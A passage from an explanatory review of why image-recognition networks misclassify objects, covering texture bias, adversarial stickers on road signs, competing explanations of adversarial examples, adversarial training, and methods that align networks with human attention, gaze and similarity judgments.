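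To separate the two explanations, researchers need to raise shape bias without adding variety to the training images. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposes changing a network's pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring parts of an image. If two networks train on the same photographs and differ only in their pooling, the photographs can't explain any difference in robustness. If the network with more shape bias also resists noise better, that would favour shape as the cause, although the new pooling could help in some other way.

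A network's shape bias is a poor guide to how well it will recognise hidden objects. Of the four networks in the original test, AlexNet had the highest shape bias and VGG-16 the lowest, yet VGG-16 named more of the partly hidden vehicles in the study by Zhu and colleagues. This doesn't mean that shape bias is harmful, because VGG-16 is a stronger network in general.

Other researchers degrade the training pictures instead of repainting them. Connor Parde's poster "Better Models Through Worse Images", listed in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* (2026), is about how training with degraded images helps align convolutional networks with people. Closer alignment need not mean fewer errors. A network that does well on blurred pictures after training on blurred pictures may have learned only how to handle blur.

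### Which errors texture predicts

If models rely on texture more than shape, they should make errors when an object keeps its shape but most of its surface changes or disappears. Silhouettes, line drawings, cats with elephant skin and butterflies filled with crosses all fit this prediction. A car wrapped in a photograph of a forest might too.

A preference for texture predicts the wrong result for objects in unusual orientations. A school bus on its side has a different outline from an upright one but is just as yellow, so a network that relied on texture should cope better than a person who relied on shape. Yet people with enough time did far better than the image networks on the rotated objects that Ollikka and colleagues showed them. The preference predicts little about objects in unusual places, because their texture and shape are unchanged.

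Stickers fall in between because they change only part of the surface. Suppose a classifier chooses between "stop sign" and "billboard". The sign's surface adds 4 to the stop-sign score and its outline adds 1, while "billboard" scores 3, so the probability of "stop sign" is 88 percent. If a sticker hides a fifth of the surface and adds nothing of its own, the stop-sign score falls to 4.2 and the probability to 77 percent. The classifier still gets the sign right, even though it relies on the surface four times as much as on the outline. The score falls to 1 and the probability to 12 percent only if something replaces the whole surface, as in the conflict pictures.

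This matches what Bayzidi and colleagues found with randomly placed ordinary stickers. The stickers in the most harmful positions did cause errors on the 30 km/h sign by hiding the 3. But every round speed limit sign has the same outline, so an observer who relied on outlines could not have told 30 from 80 either, and a digit is a small shape, not a texture. In the strict sense that Geirhos and colleagues use, a flat painted sign has hardly any texture, and a bias measured on photographs of animals and household objects may not carry over to a classifier trained only on signs.

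The yield sign is the best case for a difference in strategy between people and networks. It is the only triangle in the German collection that points downwards, so its outline should be enough to identify it. Yet the networks almost always misclassified it when ordinary stickers were in the worst positions. A person would probably still recognise it if the stickers left most of the border showing, though nobody tested this. The networks may have responded to a red-edged triangle with something in the middle, which also describes many warning signs, and given too little weight to its direction. That would be a failure to use the arrangement of parts, much like the one Baker and Elder found with animals, rather than a preference for texture.

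Eykholt's stickers are harder to explain either way. They left the stop sign's outline intact and most of its lettering legible, yet the classifier labeled it a speed limit sign. Reliance on texture might make a network easier to mislead, but it doesn't explain why one arrangement of black and white pieces so consistently produces one particular wrong answer. In the billboard example, the sticker would have to do more than hide part of the sign. If it also added 2 to the billboard score, "billboard" would become the top answer, with a probability of 69 percent. The added evidence may be a texture, a piece of contour, or a pattern that means nothing to people, and a cue-conflict test can't distinguish among these.

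## Other explanations of adversarial stickers

A preference for texture does not explain why a few black and white stickers made a classifier label a readable stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Researchers have proposed several other explanations for adversarial examples, but mostly for attacks that change every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. A sticker changes a small part of the picture a great deal, so an explanation that holds for faint changes might not hold for stickers.

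### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks fail on adversarial examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. When these examples were first found, some researchers suspected instead that the networks were too irregular, with scores that jumped unpredictably between similar pictures.

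A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each input by at most e, the most harmful choice is to push every input up or down according to the sign of its weight:

largest change in score = e × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

The limit e stays the same for larger pictures, but the sum of the weights' sizes keeps growing. For example, a classifier might have 150,528 inputs (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), each on a scale from 0 to 1 and with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each input by 1/255, a single step of brightness, can move the score by 5.9. That would easily change the answer in the earlier example, where "stop sign" beat "billboard" by 5 to 3. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.015.

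Goodfellow and colleagues first tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. When they changed every pixel's value by 0.25 in the most harmful direction, the error rate rose to 99 percent, although people can still read such digits easily. For a neural network, they calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the training penalty, then changed it that way. A network trained on all ten digits then got 89.4 percent wrong. Training it on digits with random noise of similar strength hardly helped, as one would expect given that random changes cancel out.

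The linear explanation also accounts for why different models often give the same wrong answer. If they all roughly follow the linear rule that best fits the training pictures, they will have similar weak directions. Goodfellow and colleagues took the digits they had altered to fool a neural network and gave them to a linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. When the neural network was compared with a much less linear model, the figure was 54.3 percent.

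Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the explanation's main assumption. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper found that a picture and its adversarial copy lay in different regions, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, which requires both pictures to lie in the same region, but the effects of small changes can still add up along a path that bends many times.

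Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also trace the problem to the number of dimensions. They consider all the pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in:

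effective dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If pictures vary equally in two directions and not at all in others, the result is 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the result is about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each photograph made of 3,072 numbers. The set of images that an ordinary network assigned to a class had an effective dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that class. A set that spreads in almost every direction comes close to every picture, so a photograph of a dog is never far from an image the network labels a cat. In a simplified model where each class is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension of the class rises from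 very low to 3,072.

Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had classes of lower dimension, though even the best networks' classes had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and training a network to resist attacks could change both its resistance and the dimension of its classes without one causing the other. The figure of 10 comes from photographs, but people would also accept drawings and noisy pictures of cats, so the difference between people and networks is probably smaller than it looks.

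The linear sum also applies to a sticker, but only the inputs under the sticker change, and each can change far more. Suppose a sticker covers 5 percent of the picture in the example classifier and changes each input under it by 0.5. The best possible pattern would move the score by about 38, and a random one by about 0.4. This fits the finding that optimised stickers caused errors while randomly placed ordinary ones mostly did not.

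However, the calculation assumes that the attacker can raise or lower each input separately. Each black or white sticker on the stop sign covered many neighbouring pixels with one colour, so many of its effects on a pixel-by-pixel sum would cancel out. The stickers also worked from 15 camera positions, although moving the camera puts them over different pixels with different weights. A convolutional network can respond to a pattern wherever it appears, because it applies the same weights across the whole picture. An explanation based on this has to include which patterns the network has learned to respond to, as well as how many pixels the attacker can change.

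### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks learn faint patterns that help predict the correct label but that people cannot see or make sense of, and that attacks work by changing these patterns.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number that a model can compute from a picture. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, such as cats and dogs, a feature is useful if the label times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Suppose one feature is +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, another is +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and an attacker can shift either by up to 0.3. For a picture of a cat, the attacker can lower the first feature only to +1.7,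 which still indicates a cat, but can lower the second to −0.1, which indicates a dog. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using the second feature, because it separates cats from dogs perfectly when nobody has altered the pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features by building a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

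They picked the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as changing all dogs to cats and all cats to ships. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test photographs classified correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
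| Altered photographs with random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. The version with the fixed rule is the stronger test, because a network that learned from the visible dogs would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network scored 43.7 percent, which it could only do by learning from the faint changes. Those changes must therefore resemble something in ordinary photographs of the new class.

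This explains why adversarial examples often fool several networks, since different networks can learn the same faint patterns from similar pictures. When the researchers trained five network designs on the altered set, the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns are useful across different ways of training. They built one training set that mainly carried the non-robust features of an ordinary network and another that mainly carried the robust features of a network trained to resist attacks. They trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which learn without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. For each way, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from training on ordinary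 photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks had the same design.

Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That is a good reason to doubt that the patterns capture much about what cats are. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they cause errors, because an ordinary sign classifier learns from labelled pictures, the one setting in which the patterns worked well.

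Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training made a network fairly robust if its pictures contained only robust features, which suggested that the weakness comes from the data. In a second, more damaging result, Li and colleagues attacked such a network with a stronger method, and in one test it got only 12.4 percent of the pictures right. Removing the faint patterns from the training pictures is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

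Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not all adversarial examples use predictive patterns. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not transfer to other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

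The patterns may also be less alien than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people and networks may use overlapping evidence but weigh small details differently.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, their experiment is strong evidence of a strategy difference, since the network relies on information that people do not use. This difference is separate from which areas of a picture each relies on and whether each favors shape or texture. A person and a network could both rely on a cat's face, while the network also responds to a faint pattern in the fur. Maps of the areas that influenced their answers might then look the same, so training a network to use the same areas as people could fail to remove the weakness.

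It is less clear how much of this applies to stickers, because whether a feature is robust depends on what the attacker is allowed to change. A faint change to every pixel cannot remove the digit 3 from a 30 km/h sign, but a sticker can cover it. The 3 is therefore a non-robust feature under sticker attacks, and people use it too, so a sticker that works by hiding the 3 is not evidence that people and machines use different strategies.

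The stickers on the stop sign are better candidates for another explanation, since they left the word legible. They may have contained patterns that the classifier had learned from speed limit signs, or they may have exploited a weakness specific to that classifier. Testing whether stickers also fool other networks can help distinguish these possibilities. Stickers designed for research detectors failed in 28 of 30 tests on commercial cars, which suggests that much of their effect was specific to the detectors. But they could also have failed because the cars keep signs in memory.

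### Shortcuts and limited training data

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that many failures of neural networks come from shortcut learning, which their star-and-moon experiment illustrated. They think shortcuts, including the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, at least partly cause adversarial examples.

Networks learn shortcuts partly because of the training penalty. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, a cue that raises this probability from 50 to 99 percent cuts the penalty from 0.69 to 0.01. Learning a second cue that raises the probability to 99.9 percent lowers the penalty by only another 0.009. Once a simple cue works on nearly all the training pictures, learning the others therefore reduces the penalty very little. Geirhos and colleagues cite extreme cases in which a network's decision depends on a single predictive pixel.

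This explanation predicts that a classifier that recognises stop signs by their lettering alone will fail when a branch covers the letters, but not when it covers only the outline. It also predicts that the type of occluder matters less than which part it covers. Some of the earlier results do not fit these predictions well. Networks had particular trouble with fences, which cover a little of every part of an object, and changing only the colour of a stripe could change a network's accuracy.

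The shortcut explanation fits errors on objects in unusual places better. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can learn to use grass to identify cows, which makes a cow on a beach hard to recognise. This shortcut should also make a network report animals that are not there, and Geirhos and colleagues report that an empty green hillside can be labelled a herd of grazing sheep. The camera-trap experiment also fits this explanation, since cropping out most of the background nearly halved the rise in errors at new locations.

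A network that relies on a few cues should fail when a sticker hides or imitates them. The German sign networks would be a plausible example if they did neglect which way the yield sign's triangle points.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding training pictures rarely solves the problem, because larger collections usually contain the same regularities. A million more pictures of cows on grass would only strengthen the association between cows and grass. Pictures that break the association are more useful. This may be why quadrupling the number of camera-trap pictures per location helped so little, while training on coloured patches helped a network recognise objects behind similar patches.

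Animals and people also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be telling apart subtle colours. That was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. People can also learn the wrong rule if it is good enough to pass the test.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it can be circular. A shortcut is by definition a rule that fails on a different kind of picture, so saying that a model must have used a shortcut because it misread a stickered sign only restates the failure, much as the reliability gap does. The explanation becomes informative when researchers name the rule first and then predict which pictures will cause errors, as they did with grass and cows.

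### Training on attacked pictures

If a network fails because it relies on features that an attacker can change, the obvious remedy is to attack it during training. In this method, called adversarial training, a program alters each training picture to increase the network's penalty, then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered picture. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

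Such results can be misleading because they depend on the attack used. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of defences that seemed to work until someone tried a different attack. One leading defence was broken in less than a year. Many had only hidden the information that attackers used to find harmful changes, so the network was as easy to fool as before. Researchers therefore now use standard collections of strong attacks, such as AutoAttack, which combines four. Even so, measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still gets right under attack, can overstate the true figure but not understate it, because a better attack may exist.

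Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached a record 73.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In tests by Salvatore and colleagues, an ordinary network that scored 94.8 percent on unaltered pictures scored zero under such attacks. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but the record-setting network still misclassified more than a quarter of the pictures under attack, even though CIFAR-10 is one of the simplest collections that researchers use.

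Adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training when each picture is altered in ten steps. The record network trained on 500 million samples, most of them computer-generated. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.7 percent, while the best ordinary networks score close to 100. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss of accuracy is expected, because the training reduces the network's use of features that are helpful but fragile.

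To estimate how far the method could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results:

penalty = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 percent even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

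They then tested people on the attacked pictures. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 pictures that the record network had got wrong and correctly named about 64 percent on average. Assuming people would get all the other 7,371 right, the researchers estimated human accuracy at 90.5 percent, very close to the projected limit for networks.

The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that the attack had left no clear object of the original class. In about two fifths of these, most of the team saw the same wrong object as the network. The network arguably gave the right answer for those altered pictures, but the benchmark marked it wrong. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent, but the reliability gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures therefore don't explain why people do better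 than the network, although they do prevent both from reaching 100 percent on the benchmark.

The agreement between the two limits is weaker evidence than it looks. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they never saw the pictures the network got right, some of which might have fooled them. The attack also targeted one network and would produce different pictures against a better one. The 90 percent figure for networks is a projection far beyond anything the researchers trained.

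These results don't show that adversarial training protects against stickers. The record network learned to withstand changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, while a black sticker on a white letter can change a pixel by more than 200. Researchers can train networks on stickered pictures instead, but resistance to one kind of change may not carry over to the other.

### One cause or several

The three explanations differ in how much they cover.

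| Explanation | Optimised stickers | Partly hidden objects | Unusual context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes add up | Explains why optimised patterns do more harm than random ones, but not why stickers work from many positions | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Networks use predictive patterns that people do not | Plausible, but the main experiment used faint changes to the whole picture | Applies only if the occluder hides or imitates such a pattern | Applies only if the pattern is in the background |
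| Networks learn shortcuts | Predicts errors when a sticker hides or imitates a cue | Predicts errors when the occluder hides a cue, but not the effects of fences or colour | Predicts errors when the usual setting is missing |

Shortcut learning is the only one of the three explanations that makes predictions about all three kinds of error, though it does not account for every result. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) also see traces of it in both adversarial examples and failures in new settings, and argue that a single method might eventually detect all such shortcuts. But even if these errors all come from shortcuts, one remedy may not fix them all. One network might rely on grass, another on a digit and a third on an invisible pattern, and a network that stops relying on grass may still respond to the invisible pattern.

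Some of the errors also have causes other than shortcuts. A network may need more than a single pass to recognize a partly hidden object. Even sensible use of an object's surroundings can mislead a network, as it does people.

The designer of an optimised sticker can search through a vast number of patterns and keep the one that causes the most errors, whereas a branch falls across a sign by chance. The search could find a single weakness even in a network that copes with nearly every branch and odd location. A successful sticker is therefore poor evidence about why the same network fails on a sign behind leaves.

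All three kinds of error plausibly come partly from training, which rewards networks for using any evidence that predicts the label. But this explanation is too general to predict which signs a network will misread. A more specific explanation, such as reliance on one digit or on the background, might predict that, but it is unlikely to apply to all three kinds of error.

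## Training models to look and judge as people do

The third premise is that models make fewer errors when they rely on the same evidence as people. In one test, a network trained on repainted photographs relied more on shape. Other methods teach a model which parts of a picture people find useful, where people look, or which objects people consider alike.

### Four meanings of attention

Researchers often describe the goal of such training as human-like "attention", but they use the word for at least four things.

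Looking can mean gaze, or where the eyes point. An eye tracker can record gaze, but people don't always make use of what they look at. In the giant toothbrush experiment, some people looked straight at the toothbrush and still reported that it wasn't there.

Attention can also mean the regions people need to recognise an object. Finding these regions requires an experiment that shows people only part of a picture, because they may look directly at a region that doesn't help them or use one they see only in their peripheral vision.

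In each layer of a transformer, numbers called attention weights determine how much the description of one image patch draws on the others. A large weight shows that information passed from one patch to another, but later layers may make little use of it.

Finally, attention can mean an attribution map, an estimate of how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer. A common method is to calculate how much a category's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If brightening one pixel raises the "stop sign" score by 0.02, and brightening another by the same amount raises it by 0.001, the first pixel counts 20 times as much. The calculation only holds for small changes, so the map may not predict what happens when a sticker covers a whole region.

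### A game for finding useful regions

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) used an online game called ClickMe to map the image regions people find useful for recognizing objects. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with the object's category written above it, and moved the mouse over the most informative parts. A neural network received only those parts, plus a little of the surrounding area, and tried to classify the object. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points the sooner the network succeeded, and top scorers won gift cards.

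Between February and September 2017, 1,235 people made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They tended to choose the faces of animals and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles. Two people's maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58. Maps of different photographs still had an average correlation of 0.18, probably because photographers tend to put objects near the centre.

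The 200 most frequent players don't seem to have learned what helps the network instead of what helps people. They were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.6 percent in both).

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise things from the regions that ClickMe players had chosen. They showed 120 people partly masked pictures for 400 milliseconds and gave them 550 milliseconds in all to decide whether each contained an animal. Half the participants saw the ClickMe regions, and the other half saw regions from Salicon, a collection of mouse movements that people made while viewing pictures without a task. Researchers use these movements as a substitute for gaze. People shown the ClickMe regions reached their best performance when only 6 percent of the picture was visible, while those shown the Salicon regions didn't reach it until they could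 see the whole picture.

The image regions that interest people are therefore a poor guide to the ones they need for recognition. But the experiment shows only that the ClickMe regions are enough to tell animals from other things. Showing that people need those regions would have required hiding them and leaving the rest of the image visible. People who can't see a dog's face may still recognise the dog from its legs and tail.

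Linsley and colleagues also used the maps in training. They added a module to ResNet-50 that multiplies the network's intermediate results by a mask, so some regions count for more than others. They also added a training penalty that grew the more this mask differed from the human map. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Trained on the ClickMe photographs | Trained on all of ImageNet |
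|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 71.4 |
| With the module, no human maps | 46.1 | 72.7 |
| With the module and boxes drawn around the human maps | 41.9 | 72.8 |
| With the module and the human maps | 50.7 | 73.8 |

The human maps added 4.6 percentage points on the smaller set and 1.1 on the larger one. The gain may have been smaller on the larger set because only about 16 percent of its photographs had maps, or because the network had more labelled photographs to learn from.

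The boxes are a useful control because they show roughly where the object is, but not which of its parts matter. They lowered accuracy on the smaller set and made almost no difference on the larger one, which suggests that adding just any penalty on the mask is not enough to improve the network.

### The neural harmonizer

A network can direct its mask to the right region and still base its answer on something else. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, therefore worked on the attribution map instead. They call their method the neural harmonizer. For each training photograph with a ClickMe map, a program takes these steps:

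1. It runs the photograph through the network and computes the usual classification penalty.
2. It computes the network's attribution map for that photograph.
3. It makes several copies of the attribution map and the human map, each blurrier and smaller than the last. Human maps are imprecise, and the coarse copies reward a network for using the right region even if it doesn't match every pixel.
4. It subtracts each map's average, divides by its standard deviation, and sets all negative values to zero. This puts both maps on the same scale and keeps only the regions of above-average importance.
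5. It measures the distance between the two maps at each size and adds up the distances.
6. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty:

total penalty = classification penalty + a × (sum of the distances between the maps) + b × (sum of the squared weights)

The constants a and b set the strength of the last two terms. For photographs without a human map, the program leaves out the distance between maps.

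Suppose a picture of a monkey has four regions: face, body, branches and sky. Their values are 8, 2, 1 and 1 in the human map, and 2, 2, 7 and 1 in the network's map. After step 4, only the face remains in the human map and only the branches in the network's, each with a value of about 1.7. The distance between the maps is about 2.4. If the network's values change to 7, 2, 2 and 1, only the face remains in both maps, and the distance falls to about 0.01.

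Before trying the method, Fel and colleagues measured how well 84 existing networks agreed with people. They divided the rank correlation between each network's maps and the human maps by the correlation between two groups of people, which was 0.66. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38 percent of the human level. More accurate networks tended to agree less with people, and the most accurate, at 85.8 percent on ImageNet, reached only 22 percent. Only half of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than the average of all those maps did, and that average mostly marks the centre of the picture.

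The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7 to 72.6 percent and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4 percent. ResNet-50 and VGG16 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's agreement with people rose a lot, but its accuracy barely rose.

The improved maps alone are weak evidence of a new strategy, because the penalty acts directly on them. In a separate experiment that provides better evidence, the researchers showed 199 people greyscale pictures that revealed between 1 and 100 percent of an object's most useful parts, and asked whether each contained an animal. The harmonised transformer's accuracy increased with the visible share much as people's did, although its training had not included this task. The ordinary transformer needed a larger share to be visible.

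The transformer's attention weights hardly changed. When the researchers combined the weights from all layers into one map, its correlation with human maps was 0.39 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonised one. Someone who looked only at attention weights would have concluded that the training had failed. Fel and colleagues suggest that the harmonizer changed how the transformer turns information into a decision rather than how it allocates attention.

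### Attacks on harmonised networks

If a network relies on the parts of an object that people use, an attacker may have to change those parts to fool it. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,000 photographs. For each network and photograph, a program that could alter any pixel searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a different answer. The researchers recorded the size of the change and how closely its location matched the ClickMe map.

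They first attacked 283 existing networks. The more accurate networks generally took larger changes to fool, but those changes fell less on the regions that people find useful. For the most accurate network, which scored 89.6 percent on ImageNet, the correlation between the changes and the human map was −0.15, so the attack tended to change regions that people consider less important.

Attacks had to be larger to fool harmonised networks than comparable ordinary ones, and they changed features such as a monkey's face. The average change needed to fool a harmonised ResNet-50 was 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The harmonised network was therefore less resistant to attack, but it was 14 percent more accurate on ordinary photographs. Every attack in the study eventually succeeded, including those on harmonised networks.

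Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack on features people use is less dangerous because it will affect people too, but they did not show the altered pictures to anyone. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people were far less sensitive than networks to small alterations, which is a reason to doubt the argument. A change that makes a network misread a monkey's face may only make the face look slightly odd to a person.

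The harmonizer also makes the location of the attacks less surprising. The attack program chose which pixels to change by calculating how each would affect the network's output. The harmonizer trains a network to make nearly the same quantities resemble a human map, so attacks that follow them will tend to land on the regions highlighted in that map. A different method of attack might find a smaller change elsewhere. The researchers found a similar overall pattern when they tried a slower, more powerful method on 100 networks, but they used only 100 photographs.

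Closer agreement with people did not consistently improve accuracy. The researchers trained four versions of the transformer MaxViT with different settings of the harmonizer. Agreement ranged from 45.3 to 59.0 percent, but accuracy stayed between 78.1 and 78.6 percent, and the version that agreed most with people was the least accurate. The differences in accuracy are too small to show that agreement lowers it, but they suggest that once a network has had some of this training, making its maps more like people's may improve accuracy little.

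Agreement between maps is only one way a network can resemble people. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper on whether human-like models are more secure, uses measures based on brain activity, behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. A network could score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### More accurate but less like primates

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that better networks are no longer better models of the brain. They compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with three measures of their similarity to primate vision.

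One measure used recordings from a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. Researchers fitted a linear formula to predict some of the recordings from a network's internal activity, then tested it on the others. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in the recordings, but got worse among more accurate networks. The same reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of a picture, and in networks' agreement with ClickMe maps.

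The researchers also compared the networks with the five people who had spent weeks labelling ImageNet pictures for Shankar and colleagues. About 30 percent of the networks were as accurate as these people, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the monkey recordings no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

This counts against a broad version of the third premise. Networks kept getting better at recognising ordinary photographs as the evidence they relied on became less human-like, so that task does not require human-like evidence. But the extra accuracy might not carry over to stickered signs or hidden objects. Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks may have improved partly by using shortcuts in ImageNet.

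Results with transformers make that suggestion hard to apply to every kind of error. Attacks on transformers fell less on the regions people find useful than attacks on convolutional networks did, yet transformers were better at recognising partly hidden objects in the tests by Kassaw and colleagues. This shows that a design can agree less with people on one measure and still come closer to human reliability. Because the two designs differ in many ways, the results don't show that human-like maps are a disadvantage.

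It is also debatable how much the decline reveals about strategies. A newer network's attribution map might match people less well simply because it is noisier. Fel and colleagues checked this by shrinking the maps to a quarter and a sixteenth of their size, which smooths out fine noise, and the decline remained. The brain recordings face the objection that Bowers and colleagues raised against using predictions as evidence of shared workings. By the same reasoning, a poorer prediction doesn't prove that a network uses different evidence from a monkey.

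Linsley and colleagues could not trace the decline to the networks' design or training. Among the more accurate networks, differences in type, size or training data did not explain which ones predicted the brain recordings better. Harmonised networks, however, predicted the recordings better than ordinary ones. Because the harmonizer uses only human clicks, this is further evidence that it changes more than the attribution map.

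### Training on gaze

Gaze is less deliberate than the way ClickMe players choose regions, and researchers can record it while people do work they would do anyway, such as reading X-rays.

*Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) combines gaze data with the features of a pre-trained vision transformer to discourage shortcuts. It shows pictures that the gaze-guided model classified correctly but an ordinary transformer misclassified while focusing on the wrong region. These examples illustrate the idea, but a fair test also has to count the pictures that only the ordinary model classified correctly.

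*GazeRIB* (2026) measures the effect on chest X-rays, where a classifier might otherwise learn from a hospital's metal token instead of the lungs. Four convolutional networks trained with the pooled gaze of several readers improved by 10.4 to 14.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Transformers gained little or got worse. Swin, for example, improved by less than a tenth of a point with the full pool of readers and did worse with every smaller selection.

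The harmonizer helped a transformer most, so the two methods' results differ on which kind of network benefits from human guidance. The tasks and training methods differ too much to identify the reason. But if relying on the evidence people use were helpful in itself, it is not obvious why it would help ResNet-50 but not Swin read an X-ray.

Gaze also made the models' confidence more accurate. A well-calibrated model is right in 90 percent of the cases where its confidence is 90 percent. When the models classified X-rays as normal or abnormal, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.142 without gaze, 0.116 with one reader's gaze, and between 0.069 and 0.080 with several readers' gaze. Better calibration could help a car even if it misread just as many signs, because it could slow down when its confidence was low.

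Vision-language models that follow human gaze more closely don't always give better answers. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B on reading charts, counting and searching. A larger model used human gaze data to produce training examples for Qwen. When the examples had to use all of the gaze data, Qwen answered less accurately than when the examples could use a subset, even though it matched human gaze more closely (1.04 against 0.82, on a scale where two groups of people reach 1.97).

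The best method treated gaze as a suggestion that the larger model could depart from. After further training without gaze, Qwen was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with the subset method, and it also matched human gaze better. People look at places that turn out not to matter, especially when searching, and a model that has to copy every glance may learn to look there too.

### Training on judgments of similarity

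As a remedy, Robbins and colleagues favour training models on people's judgments of similarity, a method that doesn't involve regions of a picture. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in *Nature*, tested this kind of training on a large scale.

They used an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. Someone who picks the shovel from a dog, a fish and a shovel treats the dog and the fish as the most similar pair.

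A network can do the same task because it represents each picture as a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a similarity score for the pair. The scores of the three pairs become probabilities the same way a classifier's scores do. If the dog and fish have a score of 2, and the other two pairs each have a score of 0, the network has a 79 percent chance of picking the shovel as the odd one out.

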